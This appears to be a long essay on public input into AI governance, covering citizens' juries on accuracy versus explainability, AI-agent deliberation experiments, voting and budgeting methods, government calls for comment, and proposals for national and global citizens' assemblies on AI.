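A survey in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) comes closer to measuring such a rate for each individual, though it was not about AI. Respondents first rated from 0 to 10 how far policy should support disadvantaged groups and how far it should support groups that contribute to the economy. They then answered 19 more times using two linked sliders, so that raising one answer could force them to lower the other. The amount they had to give up changed from round to round. Nineteen rounds is a lot to ask for one pair of goals, and the county's five wishes for its chatbot make ten pairs.

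### Accurate decisions or explained ones

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries that spent five days in February 2019 on one question, whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry and had 18 people each. The organisers recruited mainly through a job website and chose jurors to match the census. They also tried to match national opinion on automated decisions, which the organisers of the Swiss assembly did not do.

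Jurors compared three systems. System A could explain every step of its reasoning but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than an expert but could not explain its decisions. After hearing from witnesses and discussing the systems in small groups, jurors voted anonymously on which one organisations should use in each of four situations.

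| | Diagnosing a stroke | Matching donor kidneys | Shortlisting job applicants | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Chose B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose C (most accurate, no explanation) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

The last row shows what a survey that only asked about importance would have found. In medicine, that result would have been misleading. Thirteen jurors thought it important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that offered one, so at least ten valued explanations and still gave them up for accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a similar problem with a survey of 170 physicians, in which 88% preferred explainable AI but did not have to give up any accuracy to get it.

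Jurors gave several reasons for treating medicine differently. A wrong diagnosis can kill, and a badly matched kidney is wasted when it could have helped someone else. Jurors thought an explanation was less useful to a patient, who mostly needs to know that a kidney is available. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Doctors would also still deliver the news and answer questions.

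A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also doubted that there was always one best person for a job, so they valued extra accuracy less. In criminal justice, they worried that the data were subjective or biased and wanted people to be able to spot this and challenge a decision. Some thought an explanation could start a conversation that would help an offender change. Others pointed out that human decisions are often biased too, and saw AI as a possible remedy.

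The two juries agreed closely except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. A single jury could therefore have been misleading about how settled people were on hiring. Thirty-six people are too few to estimate national opinion, but a vote of 33 to 3 is unlikely to be due just to who happened to attend.

Differences between the witnesses are a more serious concern. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, the witnesses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. The kidney patient's need for a good match may have made jurors more aware of the value of accuracy, and testimony from a job applicant rejected by software might have strengthened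 the case for explanations.

The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, regardless of what real systems could achieve. Van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple, explainable model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, so nobody has to choose. When the two goals do conflict, the votes roughly bound how much extra accuracy jurors would require before giving up an explanation. Most jurors would give up a partial explanation to move from expert to better-than-expert accuracy in medicine, but most would not in hiring.

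Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should avoid a single rule on explanations for every use of AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped to fund the juries and drew on their findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. Under that guidance, organisations should consider the context in which they use a system. This is more specific than "AI should be accurate and transparent", which the jurors could easily have agreed on without having to vote.

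### Agreement on words, disagreement on budgets

AI agents that speak on behalf of individuals reached that kind of easy agreement in an experiment reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to find out whether such agents could represent people in more discussions than they have time to attend, including technical ones.

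To develop the system, the researchers used 368 simulated people, each with a life story that an AI model had written. An agent interviewed each simulated person, then joined four other agents in a group discussion. A separate AI model, the Policy Writer, revised a draft policy as the agents talked.

The agents first discussed rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. The simulated people rated how well the resulting policy represented their perspective at 4.65 out of 5 on average. They gave even the policy of a group in which they had no agent 3.97. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, much as assemblies of real people in four countries had asked for human oversight.

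The researchers then gave the agents a fixed budget to divide between four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were:

- requiring companies to get permission before using personal data;
- limiting government surveillance;
- using as little personal data as possible to build AI;
- giving people control of their data and payment for its use.

Everyone can support all four of these in a written policy, but budget shares must add up to 100%. With a budget, the outcomes varied more, and some simulated people ended up further from what they wanted.

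This experiment supports the idea that the format of a consultation can hide disagreement, but it doesn't show how divided real people are. The researchers had worded the priorities so that the simulated people would spread their budgets fairly evenly, which made a clear winner less likely. Language models may also agree with each other more readily than humans do. It is unclear what 40% of a budget for "permission before using personal data" would buy, since a legal duty on companies costs a government relatively little, so the percentages probably show only how much emphasis the simulated people put on each priority.

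### What gave an agent more influence

Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 budget discussions to see which instructions helped an agent get its way. They measured how similar the final budget was to the one its simulated person wanted. The similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15:

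100 − (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) ÷ 2 = 80.

The main experiment used models from five companies. A second one, with another 6,000 discussions and only Google's Gemini models, gave these effects:

| Change | Approximate gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| The least cooperative setting instead of the most | 3.1 points |
| Stating the preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
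| Exaggerating those percentages | 2.1 points |
| Speaking last in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |
| More logical argument, fewer personal stories | No significant gain |

The first two gains assume that the effect grows steadily across the whole range. They look small, but having an agent at all brought the final budget only 6.2 points closer to a simulated person's wishes, compared with groups where that person had no agent. Telling an agent to write long messages could therefore matter about half as much as having an agent.

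Exaggerating worked about as well as stating the true percentages in the Gemini experiment, and less well in the main one. In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude gained the most influence and a model from the French company Mistral the least, so people with access to a better model could have more say. Organisers could limit these advantages by giving everyone the same model and the same number of words.

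The researchers then recruited 746 Americans from an online panel. Each tried three processes, in random order and on different topics: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to the discussion in their place, or giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part themselves. That figure matches the results of one of their questionnaires, but on the 1-to-10 scale agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

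Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". Four in five were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, which the experiment did not include.

People also changed their own budgets, shifting an average of 15.4 points of the budget from one priority to another after joining a discussion and 13.9 points after sending an agent. Some of this could be ordinary inconsistency, because no group simply answered the question twice. It would still matter to the county, since a budget that people revise within the hour is weak evidence of settled priorities.

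### Finding common ground is a different task

Google DeepMind built an earlier and better-known system, the Habermas Machine, to produce agreement. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

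About five people first write their opinions in private. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner and rank revised versions, all without talking to each other directly.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator. Views within groups also moved closer together. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge.

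The system didn't achieve this by ignoring minorities. They made up 29% of the average divided group and had a weight of 29% in the first statement. After the round of criticism, their weight rose to 36%.

The Habermas Machine includes an election, but people rank drafts of a text rather than goals. Suppose the county asked how its chatbot should treat personal data. A draft that said "use claimants' files where this clearly helps them, with strong protection for privacy" could easily win, because supporters and opponents of reading files could both endorse it. The county still wouldn't know whether to connect the chatbot to the files. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement as the result of a fair process without fully agreeing with it, and describe some outcomes as "settled disagreement". A clear statement of what divides people can help an official, but someone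 outside the group then has to make the choice.

Larger groups could make this harder. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements". They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further steps. People could check the text at every stage, but each step could also remove the points on which they disagree.

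Some critics question whether deliberation should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Polis, which can map where groups disagree instead of producing one statement. The map might be more informative for a county with competing goals.

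### Budgets, best-worst choices and quadratic votes

Organisers who want priorities from a large number of people can use three other methods, none of which needs AI.

| Method | What people do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Budget allocation | Divide 100% between the goals | They must consider every goal at once and make the shares add up |
| Best-worst choices | Pick the most and least important goal from a short list, then repeat with other lists | Each question is easy, but there are many of them |
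| Quadratic voting | Spend tokens on votes, with each extra vote for the same option costing more | They must learn an unfamiliar rule and plan their spending |

**Budget allocation** is the most direct method, but people can shift the average by exaggerating, as they can with ratings. Suppose one resident wants to spend 60% of the chatbot's budget on accuracy and the rest on privacy, while two others want 30% for accuracy. The average for accuracy is 40%. If the first resident claims to want 100%, the average rises to 53%, closer to the 60% they want. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues look for rules that remove this incentive.

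With two goals, one solution is to add fixed, artificial votes and take the median. For three residents, these votes are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. If the residents answer 30%, 30% and 60%, the median of all seven numbers is 33%. It is still 33% if the third resident claims to want 100%, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

The artificial votes also protect minorities. If two residents want everything spent on accuracy and the third wants nothing spent on it, an ordinary median would give accuracy the whole budget. With the artificial votes, it gets 67%, in proportion to its support. Freeman and colleagues extend the method to more goals, but prove that their proportional rules sometimes choose a budget when another would suit at least one person better and nobody worse. Their proof that nobody gains by lying assumes that people care only about how far the result is from their ideal budget.

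**Best-worst choices** prevent people from calling everything important. They also avoid differences in how people use a scale, such as the higher ratings that Chinese respondents gave to all the proposals in the seven-country experiment. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, found 53 uses of the method in health. In *Stakeholder preferences for attributes of digital health technologies*, which covers a subject close to AI deployment, people repeatedly chose the most and least important of three considerations for funding digital health tools.

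The method is efficient because each answer compares one goal with all the others on the list. If a resident says that accuracy is the most important of three goals and cost is the least important, those two answers give the full ranking. With all five of the county's goals on one list, the same two answers would show which goal ranks higher in seven of the ten pairs. The results show relative importance but, like those of the conjoint experiment, don't show how much of one goal residents would give up for another unless the options include amounts. A resident who wanted privacy to win could also cheat by naming its strongest rival, accuracy, as the least important goal.

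**Quadratic voting** is meant to measure how strongly people feel, which ordinary votes don't. One vote takes one token, two votes take four, three take nine, and so on. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains that, under certain assumptions about rational voters, people will spend the extra tokens only on what they care about most.

Suppose 100 residents each have 25 tokens to spend on several county decisions. Eighty of them mildly favour letting the chatbot read files and spend one token each, which buys one vote each. The other 20 strongly object and spend all 25 tokens, which buys five votes each, so they win by 100 votes to 80. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes this protection against an indifferent majority as the purpose of the original design. In that design, people paid for votes with money, which the organiser shared out among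 the other voters. Giving everyone equal tokens removes the advantage of wealth but measures strength of feeling less well, because someone who cares only slightly about the chatbot, and not at all about the other decisions, may as well spend all 25 tokens on it.

The rule is also vulnerable to false identities. One person with 25 tokens gets five votes, but someone who registers 25 accounts with one token each gets 25 votes. To prevent this, the county would have to check voters' identities, which might keep away some residents who care about privacy.

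Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) tested quadratic voting on AI behaviour in *Aligning AI with Public Values*. In the experiment, 114 Americans discussed how a model should interpret a video of a presidential debate, then voted on how to improve the model. Some used quadratic voting and others used weighted voting, in which every vote uses the same number of tokens. The researchers also compared giving everyone equal tokens with giving 80% of the tokens to 20% of the people. The voting method affected the outcome, and quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense of political equality. The four versions of the vote had fewer than 30 people each on average, so the experiment is a better test of whether people can use the method than of what the public wants.

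People don't necessarily dislike more complicated ballots. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) notes in a review of earlier work on public budgeting that simple ballots take less effort but record preferences in less detail. In a survey reported in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), 75% of respondents preferred spreading points across projects, saying this let them express their views better, and only 19% preferred ranking the projects.

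Given enough time, public consultation can also help produce a formula for weighing competing goals. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donor kidneys. The old system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics objected that it was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. The new formula, which weighed ten factors against each other, took 20 years and many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and others.

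## Has public input changed what is deployed, and should it?

Even a consultation that makes people choose between goals may change nothing, because the body that receives the results is usually free to ignore them. Governments and companies seldom explain what they did with the public's views on AI, so outsiders have to infer it from drafts, dates and official replies.

### Written comments in three countries

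Many governments publish questions before they make policy and invite anyone to reply in writing by a deadline. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such calls for comment on AI. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a national roadmap for adopting AI ethically, and the United States about open-weight models, which outsiders can download and modify.

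| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 74% |
| Share from business | Firms 24%, trade associations 7% | 25% | Firms 9%, trade associations 3% |
| What the government published next | A response that linked comments to measures | A final roadmap much like the draft | A report that did not show what the comments had changed |

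The Australian percentages cover the 447 submissions that the government made public. Australia had the highest response rate, but that was only about one submission per 50,000 residents. Colombia received about one per 700,000, and the United States about one per million.

The American notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the call opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia made more effort, giving people two months to respond and holding an online town hall and 11 roundtables, with 549 participants in total. A public inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully reclaimed welfare payments, also reported during those two months, which may have prompted more people to write.

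Comments can be unrepresentative even when a high share of them come from individuals. Aaronson and Moreno found that the American respondents were mostly insiders with a stake in the dispute over open models, and that the anonymous ones strongly favoured openness. The feedback forms in Britain's GM debate had the same weakness.

Colombia's ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments and added the relevant ones to the roadmap. But the final version came out six days after the call closed, kept the structure and content of the draft, and did not mark any changes. In the United States, the official in charge said the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. Australia answered some submissions individually, including those from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous member of the public. It also set up a temporary expert group to design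 AI safeguards, and the group worked until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which created a body of the kind commenters had requested, although it was a temporary committee with no power to decide what anyone deploys. The three countries may also be better than average, because the researchers chose governments that publish the comments they receive. Most of the study's eight recommendations would help more people take part, for example through wider advertising and regular online town halls. These could bring in a broader range of people, but ministries could still ignore their comments.

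### Direct changes, partial adoption and no visible effect

The other consultations on AI have had equally mixed results.

| Outcome | Public input | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change | Protests by ChatGPT users, 2025 | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers, then retired it six months later |
| Direct change | British juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019 | The data protection regulator drew on their findings in its guidance |
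| Partial adoption | OpenAI's study in 19 countries, 2025 | OpenAI changed some rules but declined to allow more tailored political content |
| Partial adoption | Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic added one of its principles, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution |
| Partial adoption | Australia's call for comments, 2023 | The government set up a temporary expert group |
| No visible effect | Colombian and American calls for comments, 2024 | Neither government showed what it had changed |
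| No visible effect so far | Swiss and Snohomish County assemblies, 2025–2026 | No reports that the authorities have adopted a proposal |

Only the GPT-4o protest clearly changed which system people could use, and the protesters included paying customers who could cancel. The other successes changed written rules or guidance, or produced a committee. The British juries probably had influence because the regulator had helped pay for them and needed their answers for guidance it was preparing. Belgium's citizens' panel had no similar opportunity because it first met after negotiators had settled the EU's AI Act.

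### How to tell influence from coincidence

A government or company may adopt a public recommendation because it had already planned to do the same thing. OpenAI, for instance, intended to allow erotica for adults before the participants in its public consultation supported the idea.

The surest check is to record the plans beforehand. Suppose the county's officials write down what they intend to do about AI and give the list to an auditor before the assembly meets. The assembly makes 30 recommendations and the county adopts 18 of them, an apparently impressive 60%. If 13 of the 18 were already on the list, the assembly can account for at most five:

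5 ÷ 30 ≈ 17%.

Even those five measures might have other causes, such as a new state law. A neighbouring county without an assembly could serve as a rough control. If it adopted two of them in the same year, the assembly likely caused only the other three.

Without a list, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence. They can compare the draft with the final text, as Aaronson and Moreno did in Colombia, or look for reasons that only the public had given. A reversal is more convincing evidence than a new policy, because it shows what the decision-maker previously wanted. For example, OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o a day after removing it is hard to explain without the protests.

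Counting adopted recommendations can also miss influence. Officials may drop an unpopular plan before a consultation starts because they expect opposition, and nobody will record a recommendation against it. Arguments from an assembly can resurface in a parliamentary debate years later.

### Should the public have more say?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people's freedom to use it. Austin replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This is a serious objection because the bad things could happen to people who have never used ChatGPT. Austin also claims that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the poll Austin cites, 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted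 a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Neither figure measures how much harm people would accept for a given benefit.

Elected governments could make the choice instead, and the American government already has, by rejecting calls for a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An administration can hold an unpopular position on AI and still win an election on other issues. People in other countries, who will use the same models or compete with them for work, cannot vote in American elections.

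Low trust in AI companies is a second reason for giving the public a stronger role. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Yet the same people preferred AI developers when asked who should regulate AI, perhaps because they assumed that nobody else understood it. Distrust of companies justifies some outside check, but that check could be a regulator or a court. Independent experts were the most trusted group in Anthropic's Public Record. Consultation could even damage trust if nothing follows from it. In OECD countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

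Assemblies may also be able to settle questions that parties avoid. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, point to Ireland, where assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to referendums in which voters approved both changes. Both subjects divided the parties' own supporters, so party leaders had reason to fear them. Most assembly members had no seats to lose, although a third of those who considered marriage were serving politicians. AI is harder to handle this way. Each Irish referendum was a yes-or-no vote on one constitutional change, whereas assemblies on AI have produced lists of 20 or 30 proposals, which would be impossible to put on one ballot.

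### Who sets the question?

Whoever commissions a consultation can exclude the most important decisions and still say they listened to the public. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examined the purpose, process and results of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. These are the right things to examine because the remits could be narrow. Neither OpenAI's 2023 grants nor Meta's forums on chatbots covered whether to release a model.

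The political theorist Hélène Landemore advised OpenAI on those grants. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she complained that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. She makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Landemore campaigns for assemblies and leaves out OpenAI's 2025 study, which changed some rules. But she is right that neither company has turned its experiments into a regular process with power over major decisions.

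This doesn't prove bad faith, since a sincere pilot can also lead nowhere, and it isn't a reason to stop consulting. A better response is to have citizens, not the commissioning body, choose the topics, as Ostbelgien does through a permanent citizens' council. Landemore suggested in 2024 that a citizens' assembly could sit on OpenAI's board or alongside it. A company could also promise in advance to answer every recommendation, with reasons, by a fixed date. An essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* project includes a warning that online participation can produce engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to it.

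Even a narrow consultation leaves a public record. Anyone can now ask OpenAI why it rejected what its participants wanted on political content, and OpenAI has had to give a reason.

### Members whom nobody elected

If someone chosen by lottery to serve for four weekends makes a bad decision about AI, voters cannot remove them afterwards as they could a member of parliament.

If the assembly only advises, elected politicians still make the decision and answer for it. This reply works well for a county council or a parliament. It works less well for a company, whose executives answer to shareholders, and it fails if the assembly's decisions are binding. Ireland dealt with the problem by letting the whole electorate make the final decision in a referendum.

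Supporters of sortition see the lack of elections as an advantage. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies on advanced AI, argues that random selection protects against capture by special interests. A lobbyist can't spend years cultivating members whose names nobody knows until the draw. Lobbyists can still try to influence the organisers, the briefing and the choice of witnesses, so those need protection too.

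### Speed and secrets

Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, writes that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. The full assemblies in Česnulaitytė's data took 47 weeks on average. By the final vote, members could be judging systems that companies had already replaced.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* page replies that deliberation slows decisions just enough to make them legitimate and to take account of safety. But an advisory assembly has no power to delay a release. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* makes the more practical suggestion of bringing the same panel back quickly when something changes. Members would already know the subject, although people with jobs and children can't be on call for long.

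Some decisions can't wait a week, and some depend on information that would be dangerous to share, such as how to break into a bank's software. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* deals with both problems by dividing the work into four tasks.

| Task | Does it suit an assembly? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Say what society values and how much risk it will bear | Yes | It calls for judgement about common aims, and careful thought helps |
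| Diagnose a technical incident | No | It needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information |
| Choose an emergency response | Only by setting limits in advance | Officials must act quickly but within rules that the public has accepted |
| Judge whether officials acted properly | Yes | Members can compare what officials did with the agreed rules |

Suppose the county's chatbot starts showing claimants each other's medical details. An assembly could have decided a year earlier that staff may switch the chatbot off at once, must tell the people affected within three days, and may not restart it without an outside check. Staff could then act within minutes, and the assembly could later review whether they had followed the rules.

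The later review is harder when the facts are secret. Members might have to judge officials from a summary those officials wrote. An independent inspector with security clearance could read the full record and answer members' questions, but members would then have to trust the inspector.

### Ireland: a national assembly

The Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence has asked twice for a national citizens' assembly. According to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025), the request was one of 85 recommendations in December 2025. The committee repeated it in its second interim report in June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, who argued that AI would affect every sector and that earlier assemblies had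 created "real momentum for action". He also cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs, for better or worse.

Geoghegan belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, but a parliamentary committee can only recommend an assembly. The government would have to set it up, and parliament would decide what to do with the results.

The objections about elections and control apply less to this proposal than to most. Elected politicians would receive the advice, Ireland has experience with assemblies, and no AI company would write the question. Speed is more of a problem. An assembly that first met in January 2027 and took the average 47 weeks would finish in late 2027, two years after the committee's first request.

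The breadth of the question may be a bigger problem. The committee wants an assembly to consider how the country should deal with the transformation AI will bring, which is much broader than whether to allow same-sex marriage. The committee has already recommended transparency, accountability, AI education and yearly reports from public bodies that use AI. An assembly given such a broad question could easily spend months producing the same list. It would add more by deciding something the committee left open, such as whether a hospital may use a promising AI system before a full assessment if this shortens its waiting list.

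### The United Nations: a citizens' track

The United Nations has begun an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, wants it to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026, then recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

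Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, acts as the campaign's interim secretariat. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* had earlier set out five ways to organise such a process:

- regional panels that comment on scientific reports and AI summits;
- an independent global assembly chosen by lot, with communities organising their own assemblies around it;
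- local dialogues in many countries that follow a common framework;
- a large online process that uses technology to gather people's views;
- adding AI to the agenda of deliberations on other subjects.

Community assemblies are cheap and can reach places that a single global meeting would miss. But if anyone can organise one, people with strong views will organise more of them, as they did with the open meetings in Britain's GM debate. The Dialogue would have to report the assemblies' results separately from those of a group chosen by lot.

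The citizens' report from a dialogue would not be legally binding, so a government could welcome it without changing policy. The dialogue would matter because it would put public views before officials who otherwise hear mostly from governments and companies. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, note that the Paris AI summit of February 2025 included few public voices. The campaign also needs support from the UN's leadership, which is changing. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, point out that the secretary-general, António Guterres, who has often called for limits on AI, is leaving after ten years.

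### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal followed a series of unusual industry statements. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's systems, similar to the access employees have. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise.

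Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies could not slow down just by agreeing to. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. Landemore and Tang compared the companies' situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter would prefer a share of the stag, but one who doubts the others will go after a hare.

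With invented values, the choice for one AI company looks like this:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 3 |

Racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p*, so the company should do it only if:

4*p* > 3, or *p* > 75%.

A company that is only 60% sure its rival will slow down will race, even though both would be better off slowing down. Landemore and Tang therefore want to raise that confidence, which they think requires verification and a witness all sides trust. The outside evaluators could report whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace, but the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds, so rival companies, and especially rival governments, have little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly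 that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

The argument depends on the numbers in the table. If racing against a slower rival were worth 5, the company would do best to race whatever it expected its rival to do, and even a fully trustworthy witness would make no difference. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which Landemore and Tang say the AI race does not resemble, because a temporary lead might end in disaster for everyone, including the leader. President Donald Trump seems to disagree. Hendrix reports that when asked about a slowdown in September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might help by persuading governments that a shared slowdown is worth more than they think, but that is harder than checking who keeps a promise.

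Tang's own writing suggests that much depends on enforcement. A week before the joint essay, Tang (2026) wrote in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that under voluntary commitments alone, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang compared this with the ozone layer, where companies changed their refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol set a date. An assembly could build support for such a treaty, but only governments can sign one.

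Landemore's August essay describes how a global deliberation could run in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. This could produce a draft of a global constitution for AI within months, with differences between regions left visible.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
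3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the text, ideally convened by the United Nations.

The first stage answers the objection about speed but makes the process less independent. OpenAI, Google and Meta would ask the questions and process the answers, even though the final text might restrict them. Landemore accepts that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that a model could distort what they say. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Having several models check one another might expose some errors, but a few companies would still control all the models.

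Landemore defends an imperfect start by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations built on those constitutions. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because women waited a long time to be included. An anonymous contributor to a forum discussion, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, worries about similar delay. If the world had held a climate assembly in the early 1970s, its members might have treated air pollution as urgent and left climate change for later, and governments might have kept citing that conclusion. The contributor also doubts that AI safety would come up in most countries' assemblies. Landemore's plan partly addresses the concern about delay by letting each stage replace the one before.

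The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners invoke. She says countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. That threat might worry a country that depends on imported chips, but it is weak against the United States, home to Nvidia and most of the leading AI companies, unless the American government joins in making it. At the end of November 2026, Kornbluh reported that Trump had said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

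An assembly would also have to decide what should slow down. In a Japanese television interview, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang argued that translation software is known to be safe and should keep accelerating, while the computing power for systems that nobody understands should go to safer uses. Many people could agree with that and still disagree about whether to slow down a model that designs new medicines and finds flaws in banking software.
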